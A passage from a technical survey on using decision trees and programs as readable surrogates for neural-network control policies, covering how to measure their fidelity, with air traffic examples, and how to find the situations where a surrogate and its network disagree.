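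The program is also a questionable description of the network. It took 62 seconds a lap on the easier track, compared with the network's 54, and its steering was much smoother, with a standard deviation of 0.13 instead of 0.60. When Verma and colleagues tried both on four unfamiliar tracks, the program finished all four but the network crashed on each, so anyone using the program to predict whether the network would finish would have been wrong every time.

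This happens because of how the search selects programs. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes the method as imitation learning with DAgger, which fits step 3. But Verma and colleagues use imitation only to guide the search towards high reward, and they use reward to decide where the search starts and when it stops. They also prefer the program with fewer if-statements when two lap times are within a second. Engineers who wanted a description should base all three decisions on how closely a program matches the network, on laps that the network drove. They could then probably leave out step 3, because a program that never drives doesn't need it.

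### How large real trees are

The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* imitate drones that cooperate to reach targets on a grid. They matched the network on 91.2 percent of test states at depth 10, 95.4 percent at depth 12 and 97.9 percent at depth 15. A depth-15 tree has about 1,800 leaves, which would take five hours to read at ten seconds each. Going to depth 20 more than doubled the leaves, to about 4,200, but raised fidelity by only 0.4 points. In the diagonal example, twice as many leaves would have halved the error, so much of the remaining disagreement in the drone trees must come from something other than coarse steps.

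Better inputs helped far more than extra depth. With only the drones' 14 raw measurements, a depth-15 tree reached 78.2 percent. Adding ready-made quantities such as the distance to the nearest target raised this to 89.4 percent, and information about messages and the task accounted for the rest of the gain. Adding a ready-made quantity is like giving the tree $x + y$ as an input, so that one threshold replaces the staircase. If the display already shows the quantity, the reader doesn't have to calculate it either. For auditing, the drone paper suggests extracting pieces of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. An operator could learn a piece that small, but would also need to recognise the situations it covers.

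Even two inputs can produce a big tree. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed up to 2,048 leaves in a tree for the car in the valley, which has only position and velocity as inputs, and the tree stopped growing at 340.

Dahlin and colleagues compared ordinary and soft trees on the same task at depths from 2 to 9. The ordinary trees matched the network more closely with each added level, and from depth 7 they earned as much reward or slightly more. The soft trees matched it best at depth 5 and less well at greater depths, apparently because they fitted quirks of the training data. The depth-5 soft tree has 190 adjustable numbers, against 330 for the depth-7 ordinary tree and 1,419 for the network. Soft trees deeper than 7 had more adjustable numbers than the network.

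Descriptions that use Voronoi cells need fewer cells than most of these trees need leaves, but each cell has its own formula. Deproost and colleagues needed about 6 cells for the valley car, 56 for landing a spacecraft and 117 for the two-legged robot. Even with 117 cells, the robot earned only 226 points, compared with 313 under its network. They add cells where the network's estimate of future return for the current formula's action is lowest. On the two harder tasks, this took about a third as many cells as random placement. But an estimate may be low only because the situation is bad whatever the action, so a cell may be added where the formula already matches the network. Their results are returns, which don't measure how closely the formulas follow the network's actions.

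Another approach is to grow a large tree and cut it back. Ringer and Tokic start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, and removes a batch of the least-used ones. It then runs the smaller tree and keeps the cut only if average reward has not dropped by more than a set margin or below a fixed floor, which they call a non-inferiority test. If the tree fails, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half. It also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which shortens the tree without changing any prediction.

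For a spacecraft with continuous thrust, the 1,024-leaf tree averaged 236.5 points. The average fell to 137.9 at 116 leaves but rose to 206.4 at 32. Reward varied greatly between episodes, with standard deviations of 90 points or more, so some cuts probably pass or fail by chance.

This test measures only reward, so a tree that describes a network needs a limit on lost fidelity instead. But a single limit for all states would allow the removal of rarely used branches, which may be the ones for emergencies. Engineers could avoid this with a separate, stricter limit for emergency states. The results favour an ordinary tree that uses a few quantities operators already watch, with pruning that preserves agreement with the network in the situations that matter most.

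### Measuring ease of reading without readers

Nearly all these comparisons use size to measure readability, usually the number of leaves or the length of the program. Size is easy to measure, but it can be misleading because a smaller description can take more work to use. Someone predicting one action with Dahlin and colleagues' depth-7 ordinary tree makes at most seven comparisons and ignores the rest of its 330 numbers. The soft tree has only 190 numbers, but the full calculation uses all of them.

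A tree's size also doesn't show whether its inputs mean anything to a person. In a second experiment, Dahlin and colleagues trained trees on 96-by-96-pixel images from a racing game. Trees of depth 16 or more matched the network almost perfectly on single tracks. But each question in these trees is about the brightness of one pixel, so a person could follow a whole path through a tree without learning anything about driving. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one with unclear inputs.

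Kohler and colleagues proposed a more careful pair of measures in 2025. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the work of predicting a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading all of it. They first rewrite every policy as plain Python with each operation written out in sequence, because otherwise a network of any size could appear as a single line of code. The two measures rank policies differently, because trees run faster than small networks, but a small network can take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Time should matter more to an operator who must predict the next instruction, and size to one who must memorise the description in training.

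Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that these reproduce findings from earlier studies with people, such as the finding that trees are easier to understand than models made of equations. This check is only rough, because computing time tends to understate how hard weighted sums are for people. A processor multiplies 6.6 by 0.037 about as easily as it compares them, but a pilot finds the multiplication harder. Another of their results is probably more robust. The number of inputs best predicted how complex a good policy had to be, and none of their simple policies succeeded on a game with 180 inputs. To be readable, a description of a network with many inputs may therefore have to cover only part of its behaviour.

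Language models could also stand in for human readers. Kohler and colleagues cite a proposal by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis to score a program by having a language model explain it, but consider this too slow for thousands of policies. A bigger problem seems to be that a language model can trace hundreds of branches and interpret Python, so a program that it explains well may still be useless to an air traffic controller. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT-4.1 explain one of their programs and found that it could identify which inputs mattered most. This is evidence that the model can help write an explanation, but not that a factory planner could predict the next decision from the program or the explanation.

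Tests with people are still rare in this work. *Scheduling That Speaks* calls its programs human-readable and limits them to depth 4, arguing that people struggle with large ones. Ringer and Tokic leave user studies to future research, as do Hu and colleagues in *DiPRL*, who add that people may trust a policy too much because its syntax is readable.

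## Measuring how often the surrogate and the network agree

Because tests with people are rare, surrogates are usually justified by their fidelity, the share of states in a set $S$ for which the surrogate's action $T(s)$ matches the network's action $N(s)$. Fidelity depends heavily on which states are in $S$. A high fidelity also means little unless it is compared with the score of a much cruder description.

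### Routine flight and close encounters

In a hypothetical example, engineers test a tree on 10,000 states from simulated flights. Most are routine, but in 500 of them another aircraft is close.

| States | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine flight | 9,500 | 190 | 98% |
| Close encounters | 500 | 210 | 58% |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 96% |

The overall figure is a weighted average, $0.95 \times 98 + 0.05 \times 58 = 96$, and close encounters have so little weight that it is a very poor measure of fidelity there. Fidelity in close encounters could have been anywhere from 20 percent, if all 400 disagreements had occurred there, to 100 percent, if none had, and the overall figure would still be 96 percent. The overall figure also changes with the traffic. In a busier sector, where close encounters make up a fifth of the states, the same tree would score 90 percent.

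Engineers should therefore report fidelity separately for each kind of situation and define the situations before seeing the results, because otherwise they could draw the boundaries to favour the tree.

The margin of error on the 58 percent would be about 4 percentage points if the 500 states were independent, but states from the same encounter closely resemble one another. A two-minute encounter with a decision every 12 seconds contributes ten states, so the 500 might come from only 50 encounters. If the tree tends to be right or wrong for a whole encounter, the margin is closer to 14 points. Reporting the number of encounters as well as states would let readers see this uncertainty.

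As in training, the states can come from the network's flights or from the tree's. For a tree that will take over from the network, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* gives the average error as

$$J(T) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{T}}\left[\,\ell\big(N(s), T(s)\big)\right]$$

where $d^{T}$ is the distribution of states that the tree reaches and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. For a description, $d^{T}$ should become $d^{N}$, the distribution of states that the network reaches, as in the formula that Zhang and colleagues give.

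Some researchers select states by difficulty. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted surrogates of a Ms. Pac-Man network to only 36 states, one estimated borderline case for each pair of the game's nine actions. A test on such states would be much harsher than one on ordinary play. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, switched to fitting surrogates to every state the network visited. Both kinds of sample are valid, but agreement percentages from one can't be compared with those from the other.

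The physics-aware study also describes a variant that weights each mismatch by how much it reduces the return, as Li and colleagues did in training. Using this variant as a test could give a useless description an excellent score, because mismatches between actions with nearly equal returns would hardly count.

### Rare actions and one-word descriptions

Suppose the network in the example holds speed in 9,400 of the 10,000 states and changes it in 600. The tree's 400 errors might then divide like this:

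| | Tree: hold | Tree: change speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Network: hold** | 9,330 | 70 |
| **Network: change speed** | 330 | 270 |

Someone who ignored the tree and always expected "hold" would be right in 94 percent of states. The tree's 96 percent is only two points better. A fairer measure is the share of the crude description's errors that the tree removes:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{F - B}{1 - B}$$

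where $F$ is the tree's fidelity and $B$ is that of the best single-action description. Here it is $(0.96 - 0.94)/(1 - 0.94)$, or one third.

Two other figures from the table matter more to an operator than the overall percentage. The tree predicts 270 of the network's 600 speed changes (45 percent), and 270 of its 340 predictions of a speed change are correct (79 percent). A pilot relying on this tree would get few false alarms but no warning of more than half the speed changes. If engineers need a single number, they can average the fidelity for "hold" (99 percent) and for speed changes (45 percent). The result, 72 percent, is less misleading than the overall percentage.

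Qian and colleagues report an extreme case in which one of their Ms. Pac-Man networks chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. The tree that imitates it is a single leaf, so its perfect agreement is trivial, and they say that results for this network carry no information. The problem is harder to notice when a network chooses one action 94 percent of the time.

Fidelity also makes no distinction between a late prediction and a completely wrong one. If the network slows an aircraft down and the tree predicts the same manoeuvre 12 seconds later, that counts as one mismatch, just as it would if the tree had predicted acceleration for that step, which would probably surprise a pilot much more. Engineers could report how many mismatches disappear when they allow the timing to differ by one step.

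### Speed advice for converging aircraft

Guo and colleagues provide the most relevant figures, because they meant their trees for pilots and air traffic controllers. Every 12 seconds, the interval at which radar updates an aircraft's position, their networks choose among the same three speed instructions as Brittain and Wei's. They ran the networks in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, on two route layouts with several intersections and randomly timed arrivals.

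They imitated two networks. D2MAV-A weighs the surrounding aircraft by their estimated importance, and D2MAV-NC comes from earlier work that considered only the closest ones. Guo and colleagues gave D2MAV-A a fixed number of neighbouring aircraft to make the two comparable. For each network they trained soft trees, and ordinary trees for comparison. They then measured fidelity on 100 further simulated episodes. These are the percentages for soft trees with rescaled inputs and for ordinary trees:

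| Layout and network | Tree | Depth 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D2MAV-A | Soft | 68.49 | 76.34 | 78.55 | 78.35 | 76.71 | 78.17 |
| A, D2MAV-A | Ordinary | 69.34 | 67.67 | 74.33 | 75.53 | 73.05 | 76.42 |
| A, D2MAV-NC | Soft | 46.61 | 87.76 | 90.75 | 94.15 | 95.10 | 95.80 |
| A, D2MAV-NC | Ordinary | 42.87 | 72.64 | 76.58 | 82.55 | 85.81 | 85.83 |
| B, D2MAV-A | Soft | 57.50 | 71.64 | 78.96 | 82.63 | 84.66 | 88.18 |
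| B, D2MAV-A | Ordinary | 44.69 | 48.43 | 59.30 | 68.63 | 71.15 | 71.30 |
| B, D2MAV-NC | Soft | 88.93 | 91.72 | 94.72 | 96.07 | 97.26 | 97.67 |
| B, D2MAV-NC | Ordinary | 71.44 | 88.96 | 88.96 | 90.70 | 90.50 | 91.66 |

In layout A, the same method at the same depth gave 78.55 percent agreement for one network and 90.75 percent for the other, so a good score for one network does not mean another will score as well.

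Extra depth did not always help. For D2MAV-A in layout A, the soft tree did best at depth 3. Guo and colleagues suggest that deeper soft trees have too many parameters for the training to cover, but this doesn't explain why the ordinary tree lost almost two points between depths 1 and 2. A depth-2 tree has at most three questions, which is hardly enough to overfit. Some of the difference may come from which episodes the simulator happened to generate. The tables have no margins of error, so differences of a point or two should be given little weight.

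Training can also fail in less obvious ways. Rescaling the inputs usually raised fidelity, but it lowered the fidelity of the one-question soft tree for D2MAV-NC in layout A from 67.77 to 46.61 percent. Rescaling doesn't change what a weighted sum can express, so the drop must come from a poor fit, not a limit of the tree's form.

A soft tree with only one question agreed with the network surprisingly often, 88.93 percent of the time. A pilot could not easily use that question as a rule, because it is a weighted sum of about forty numbers describing six aircraft. The ordinary one-question tree, which a person could apply at a glance, reached 71.44 percent.

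Guo and colleagues compare their trees with random choice, at 33.33 percent, but not with a rule that always holds the current speed. Such a rule might have done nearly as well, because the network probably holds often. Its reward includes a small penalty for every speed change. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020), which introduced D2MAV-A, used a similar penalty and found that it greatly reduced speed changes.

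The scores of the ordinary one-question trees are a rough upper limit on what any constant action could have scored. Each of a tree's two leaves outputs the most common action among its training rows, so on the training data the tree matches at least as many states as any constant action. The test episodes were different but came from the same simulator, so always holding would have scored at most about 69 percent for D2MAV-A and 43 percent for D2MAV-NC in layout A, and about 45 and 71 percent in layout B.

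The soft trees for D2MAV-NC do much better than a constant prediction. The depth-6 tree in layout B makes at least 90 percent fewer errors. For D2MAV-A in layout A, the reduction could be as small as 30 percent.

With five instructions a minute for each aircraft, even a tree with a good score will regularly make wrong predictions. At 78.55 percent agreement, someone who follows one aircraft with the tree should expect about one wrong prediction a minute. At 97.67 percent, it would be one every eight or nine minutes, but an air traffic controller watching ten aircraft would still see more than one a minute. These rates assume the reader uses the complete soft tree rather than the simplified display. Guo and colleagues do not break the scores down by action or by how close the aircraft were.

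### Delays before take-off

Air traffic flow planners work on a slower timescale, adjusting flights hours or days ahead. *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings* (Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that delays flights to keep the number entering each sector of Spanish airspace within its hourly capacity. A day has more than 6,500 flights, all using the same network. At each simulated step before take-off, the network can add between 0 and 10 minutes to a flight's delay. It is a deep Q-network (DQN), which picks the option with the highest estimated future reward.

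Kravaris and colleagues imitated these estimates with eleven stochastic gradient trees, one for each possible delay. Such a tree grows as data arrives, and it adds a question only when a statistical test finds enough evidence that the question will reduce its error. The forest's choice is the option with the highest predicted value:

$$T(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the trees' prediction of the network's estimate. The training data came from 400 episodes in which the network at first acted mostly at random and gradually followed its own policy more. This gave the trees a wide range of states. For testing, they used an episode with only 4 percent random exploration, which is close to how the network would behave in service.

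Forests trained separately for each of six busy days agreed with their networks on 89.5 to 96.6 percent of choices about delays. The range was 92.4 to 97.6 percent when flights could first switch to a lower route to avoid a crowded sector. With delays only, a forest trained on four of the days in succession agreed on 94.2 and 92.1 percent of choices on the remaining two days. On one of those days, it agreed more often than the forest trained for that day.

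However, training the forest on the other three days lowered agreement on the first day from 96.6 to 92.8 percent. Kravaris and colleagues describe accuracy on earlier days as consistently improving, which is not true of the first day. Engineers who update a surrogate should repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

The study also measured how far the trees' predicted values were from the network's. Over the four days of training, the average error rose from around 1 to between 2.3 and 3.2, depending on the option, yet the trees and the network made the same choice 96.4 percent of the time on the fourth day. Error and agreement can differ in this way because the choice depends only on which option has the highest value. If the network's values are 10, 9 and 2, predictions of 13, 12 and 5 are each off by 3 but lead to the same choice. Predictions of 9.4, 9.6 and 2 have an average error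 of only 0.4 but lead to a different choice. Agreement on the choice is therefore the better measure for someone who wants to know what the network will do.

As with the speed advisories, there is no constant baseline for comparison. On the three days with published delay figures, fewer than a quarter of flights received a delay of five minutes or more, and even a heavily delayed flight can have many steps where no delay is added. "Add nothing" was therefore probably the right prediction in most states, so the forest's 90-odd percent may be less impressive than it seems.

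The forest is also much too large to read whole. Its trees were 24 to 28 questions deep after one day of training and up to 35 deep after four days. Kravaris and colleagues therefore show the conditions on one path, such as the eight that led to a decision not to delay a particular flight. They use paths through the trees for other delays as counterarguments. A person predicting a choice by hand would still have to follow a path through each of the eleven trees and compare the results.

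Unlike Guo and colleagues, they tested their system with experts. Over three days at a Spanish air traffic research centre, operators worked through eight exercises, some by hand and others with partial or full automation. The operators found the detailed explanations useful while learning the system but consulted them much less during operations, except when a solution was complex. They also asked for explanations that covered more decisions at once. The evaluation used observation, debriefings and questionnaires, and did not measure whether the operators could predict the network's next choice.

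### Good agreement with a poor return

Qian and colleagues give a particularly clear example of higher fidelity going with lower return. In their LunarLander task, the controller lands a simulated spacecraft by choosing among four engine commands based on eight inputs, such as height and speed. They imitated a DQN with a decision tree and with logistic regression. The logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each command and picks the most probable one.

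| Surrogate | Agreement with the network | Return, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Logistic regression earned almost twice the network's return, but it was still a worse description, since it gave a different command in 27 percent of states. The size of the gap in return may be misleading, because this was one of the weaker networks and a modest number of points can be a large percentage of a low score. Qian and colleagues respond by making return their main measure and fidelity a secondary one, but a description should be judged mainly on fidelity.

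A policy that picks one of three speed instructions at random will match any network in about a third of states on average. In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, such a policy got an average of 17.8 out of 30 aircraft through one layout without a conflict but only 10.4 through another, although its expected fidelity was the same in both.

Qian and colleagues measured the fidelity of ReShap's full trees, but they print the trees cut back to depth three so that people can read them. The 78.0 percent is therefore not the printed tree's fidelity. Engineers could calculate that from the counts at the printed tree's leaves. For example, one leaf in a Ms. Pac-Man tree covers 76,141 recorded states, and the network took the leaf's action in 75,899 of them, or 99.7 percent. Adding up the matches over all the leaves and dividing by the total number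 of states would give the printed tree's fidelity, at least on the training data. Testing people on the printed tree would not replace this calculation, because the ReShap participants had to work out the tree's action, not the network's.

### Actions that are amounts

ReShap's third surrogate, linear regression, failed because it treated the commands' numbers as quantities. LunarLander numbers its commands 0 for no engine, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. The regression computes one number and rounds it. If the left and right engines are equally good choices in a state, the average of 1 and 3 is 2, so the main engine fires. The regression's return was −258.1 percent of the network's, even for the network that the other surrogates copied with little loss of return.

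Averaging does make sense when the action really is an amount, such as a force or a turn in degrees. Counting exact matches then becomes useless, because a tree with one fixed amount per leaf will almost never hit the network's exact value. The pendulum network in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* applies a force anywhere from −3 to 3 to keep a pole upright on a cart. To compare it with a depth-7 tree, the study names two standard measures, the mean squared error and $R^2$:

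$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big(T(s) - N(s)\big)^2 \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{s}\big(T(s) - N(s)\big)^2}{\sum_{s}\big(N(s) - \bar{N}\big)^2}$$

$\bar{N}$ is the network's average action. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means that the tree does no better than always predicting that average. Plain fidelity has no such baseline. $R^2$ is also stricter than correlation. A tree whose force was always half the network's would correlate perfectly with it, but if the network's average force were zero, $R^2$ would be 0.75.

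Because $R^2$ is calculated from squared errors, a few large actions can affect it more than many small ones. Suppose a network pushes with a force of 0.2 in 98 of 100 states, half of them to the left and half to the right, and with a force of 3 in the other two, once in each direction. A tree that predicts both hard pushes exactly and no force otherwise has an $R^2$ of 0.82, but its reader would not know which way the network was about to push in the other 98 states.

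A measure closer to plain fidelity counts the states in which the difference is small enough not to matter:

$$F_\delta = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|T(s) - N(s)| \le \delta\,\big]$$

In the same example, $F_\delta$ is 2 percent with a tolerance of 0.1 and 100 percent with a tolerance of 0.3. Engineers therefore have to base the tolerance on the operator's task. For a heading change, it might be the smallest difference in degrees that would require an air traffic controller to give the aircraft a different clearance. Engineers should also report the largest error and how often the tree gets the direction wrong, because a five-degree error matters more if it changes a left turn into a right one.

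The pendulum study's text gives no value for either of its two measures. It relies on a plot in which the tree's forces form horizontal bands around the line of perfect agreement. The tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes, balancing the pole for 1,000 steps each time, but it kept switching rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, whereas the network made smooth corrections. The success rate does not capture this difference. The study separately reports that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, which is impossible if, as it also states, an episode fails beyond 0.2095. The true size of the swing is therefore unclear.

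## Finding the situations where they disagree

A fidelity score measures how often the tree and the network disagree, but not in which situations. There are good reasons to expect the disagreements to cluster, so an operator can't safely assume that the tree is equally reliable everywhere. Engineers can look for the clusters in several ways, from spending an afternoon examining the test data to running proofs that take days of computing.

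### Why disagreements cluster

Rare situations give a tree few examples. CART chooses questions that sort many rows at once, so it tends to pick one that sorts thousands of routine states over one that would separate a few dozen emergency states. This claim rests mostly on reasoning, because direct evidence would require comparing fidelity scores for rare and common states. *AI/ML for Network Security*, by Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, provides some indirect support. Their tool, Trustee, fits decision trees to classifiers of internet traffic. For their largest tree, adding the cases that earlier trees had got wrong raised fidelity by 2 to 3 percent and made the tree about 20 percent smaller.

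Pruning removes small branches first, often by design. Ringer and Tokic cut the least-used nodes, and Trustee keeps only the branches that cover the most samples. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the smaller branches often reflect quirks of the training data. But some of these branches may be for emergencies.

One of their examples shows how easily such a branch could disappear. Their test data had 3 samples of an attack called Heartbleed and about 680,000 of another attack. Before training, they balanced the data by repeating samples of the rarer classes. Heartbleed then made up 7 percent of the samples, and its branch survived when they cut the tree from 899 nodes to three branches. Without the balancing, the Heartbleed branch would almost certainly have been among the first cut.

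Slanted boundaries cause errors, as in the staircase whose error is $1/(4n)$. Real networks are less regular, but ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, provides some evidence. It gives one of five advisories, which are clear of conflict and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated a score for each advisory in 120 million situations. The resulting table was over 2 gigabytes, too large for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) tried to replace the table with something smaller. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes still gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6 percent of situations.

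Missing examples probably don't explain the errors, because the table has the right answer for every situation. Staircases may not explain all of them either. Each leaf stored average scores, and a small error in a score can change the advisory when two scores are nearly equal.

### Breaking down the score and drawing maps

The easiest way to find disagreements is to measure fidelity separately for each type of situation, using test states that engineers already have. Some situations should be chosen for their risk, such as those with little time before closest approach or a recent override, even if few test states fall into them.

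Disagreements are also easy to break down by action. The neural network that Julian and colleagues trained to imitate the advisory table matched it in 98 percent of situations overall, but in only 90 to 94 percent of those where the table advised a turn.

They also drew maps with the aircraft receiving the advisories at the centre. They coloured each possible position of the other aircraft by the resulting advisory, holding every other input fixed. Comparing the table's map with the network's shows where the two differ. A similar map of the scores showed large errors in and around a long band. The table's designers had added a penalty there to stop alerts from ending too early. It applied if an alert was already active and the two aircraft, flying straight on, would pass within 4,000 feet of each other. At the edge of the band, the score for "clear of conflict" dropped abruptly from about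 zero to −15 or lower, which the network, a continuous function, could not reproduce.

Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data, calculated it separately with a short formula, and added it back to the network's output. The match improved even well outside the band. In simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions fell from 1.85 to 1.56 per 10,000, close to the table's 1.47.

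A similar repair should work for a tree. If engineers can state an exception exactly, they can put it in front of the tree as a single rule instead of using ten leaves to approximate it. But each map shows only two inputs. A network with thirty inputs has 435 pairs, and each map also depends on the values chosen for the other 28 inputs.

### Training a second tree on the disagreements

A second decision tree can search all the inputs together. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, developed this method to compare a classifier before and after retraining. It needs only the two models' outputs, so it should work for a surrogate and a network too:

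1. Run both models on the same states.
2. Label each state 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they match.
3. Fit a decision tree to these labels, with a minimum number of states per leaf.
4. Keep the leaves that predict a difference, and write each one as a rule with a range for each input.

In a test with made-up loan applications, one rule covered applicants with a salary above 170,825, an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most 129.62. The age limit is odd because Rida and colleagues had shifted ages, salaries and education levels in part of the data to make the two classifiers differ. The rules pointed to the shifted values.

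The method works much better for some differences than for others. These are averages for electricity-market data, with at least 1 percent of the training samples in each leaf:

| Change to part of the data | Rules | Disagreements found | Flagged cases that were real disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 2.0 | 25% | 52% |
| Shuffled values | 30.3 | 51% | 57% |
| Large shift | 7.5 | 82% | 86% |

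For slight noise, removing the minimum leaf size raised the share found to 39 percent but produced about 62 rules. Raising the minimum to 10 percent left no rules.

Some of a surrogate tree's disagreements with the network are probably easier to find than others. A second tree trained to find them should readily pick out the compact block of errors left by a pruned branch. It has the same trouble as the first tree with errors along a slanted boundary, which form thin slivers.

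Step 4 can also miss regions where disagreement is common, because a leaf normally predicts a difference only if the outputs differ in more than half of its states. In the earlier 10,000-state example, the tree was wrong in 42 percent of close encounters, so a leaf covering all of them would predict "match" and produce no rule, even though it contained over half of the disagreements. Engineers should therefore look at the disagreement rate in every leaf and check the highest rates on new flights.

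### Disagreements outside the test data

A tree can match a neural network on every recorded state and still disagree with it on others. Trustee, a method for showing engineers who run computer networks whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, produced an example of this. It fits many trees to samples of the classifier's decisions, keeps the most faithful one and prunes it. It repeats this, typically ten times, and selects the pruned tree that agrees most with the rest.

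Jacobs and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted private connection, from ordinary traffic. The tree had three questions and reproduced all of the network's test decisions. Its questions, about bytes 43, 47 and 49 of each recording, exposed a flaw in the data. Recordings of ordinary traffic always began with a header that about 90 percent of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte had a different meaning in each group, and the tree was separating file formats.

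They then changed those three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary traffic. The tree's rules would now misclassify every VPN recording, but the network's accuracy didn't change. The network had other shortcuts, and its performance fell to about that of a coin toss only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The tree had correctly shown that the network could succeed without learning anything about VPNs, but it was almost entirely wrong about what the network would do with altered recordings.

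The tree and the classifier probably also disagreed about Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory. The tree identified the attack by the size of the server's largest packet. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same packet sizes but shorter connections, and the classifier recognised none of them. They fairly count this against the classifier, but the tree would presumably have labelled almost all of the new attacks correctly at its first split, so anyone using it to predict the classifier's output would have been wrong nearly every time.

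In a third case, the tree showed that an intrusion detector relied on a field that differed between traffic from inside and outside the laboratory's network. The detector's average F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, fell from 0.999 on the original data to 0.28 on traffic from a real campus.

The byte-changing test is easy to adapt. Engineers can take a recorded state, change only the inputs that the tree's path uses, and see whether the network's action changes as the tree predicts. For aircraft, they would have to make sure the new state is physically possible.

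### Searching a simulator for dangerous disagreements

Random simulation finds dangerous states slowly because several unlikely events may have to happen in a row. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to choose the random events in a simulator, such as when a pilot turns or climbs. The algorithm earns reward for causing a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and loses reward for relying on improbable events. They tested a prototype of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

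A second version of the method looks for situations where one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulators in parallel from the same random seeds and maximises

$$G = R_E(e_1 - e_2) - (1-e_1)d_1 + (1-e_2)d_2 + \sum_t\left(\log\rho_{1,t} + \log\rho_{2,t}\right)$$

where $e$ is 1 if the run ends in a near collision and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft, $\rho$ measures how likely each step's events are, and $R_E$ is a fixed bonus. The distances guide the search before it has found any failure. Starting from 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X had a near collision and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. These came from only 10 of the starting points. With the roles reversed, they found 39 paths from 22 starting points.

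Engineers could adapt this to a surrogate, but the network should fly the aircraft in both simulators, because the tree only describes it. A simulated air traffic controller would plan using the tree's predictions in the first simulator and the network's actual next actions in the second. If a near collision happened only in the first simulator, the tree's description would have caused it.

The results would depend on how realistic the simulated person is. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots always obey an advisory after five seconds, or after three seconds if it later changes, so surprise has no effect on them. A search that finds no disagreements also doesn't prove that none exist.

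### Proving what the network does in each leaf

A formal check can provide that proof, one leaf at a time. In an ordinary tree, the questions on the path to a leaf restrict each input to a range, so the leaf covers a box in the space of possible inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a solver that can check such a box. It works on networks made of ReLUs, simple units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The check goes as follows:

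1. Write down the leaf's range for each input. An input that the path never tests keeps its full range.
2. For each rival action, ask whether any state in the box gives it a better score than the leaf's action. With five advisories, that means four questions.
3. Write the network as equations. Everything except the ReLUs is a weighted sum, and each ReLU is either on or off.
4. Search for a state that satisfies all the equations. Reluplex lets some ReLUs have inconsistent values at first and repairs them one by one. It considers the on and off cases separately only for ReLUs that keep needing repair.
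5. If no such state exists for any rival, the network takes the leaf's action everywhere in the box. Otherwise the solver returns a state where it doesn't.

Suppose a tiny network scores "decelerate" at 1 and "hold" at $\max(0, g-4)$, where $g$ is the gap in miles, and chooses the action with the higher score. The leaf covers gaps from 0 to 6 miles and predicts "decelerate". If the ReLU is off, $g$ is at most 4 and "hold" scores 0, so the network chooses "decelerate". If the ReLU is on, the network chooses "hold" when $g > 5$, and the solver might return $g = 5.5$. Engineers could then split the leaf's range at 5 miles and prove that the network decelerates at every gap below that.

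Real networks are far harder to check. Katz and colleagues tested 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each, so checking every on/off combination could mean $2^{300}$ cases per network. Their solver, Reluplex, avoided nearly all of them but still took 5.4 hours to prove that one network always advises "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A similar proof for a different region took 50 hours, and a third attempt ran out of time. In another test, Reluplex took 11 hours to find a state where the network's advisory was inconsistent with the original table, confirming a problem already seen in simulations.

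Small boxes are much quicker to check. Around one test state, a box reaching 0.1 in each direction on the network's input scale took four hours, and one reaching 0.01 took six seconds. But a tree small enough to read has large boxes. Most of them will also contain at least one disagreement, and a single counterexample gives little information about how much of the leaf is wrong. The useful approach is to keep cutting the boxes until most of the space is in boxes that are either proved free of disagreements or known to contain one.

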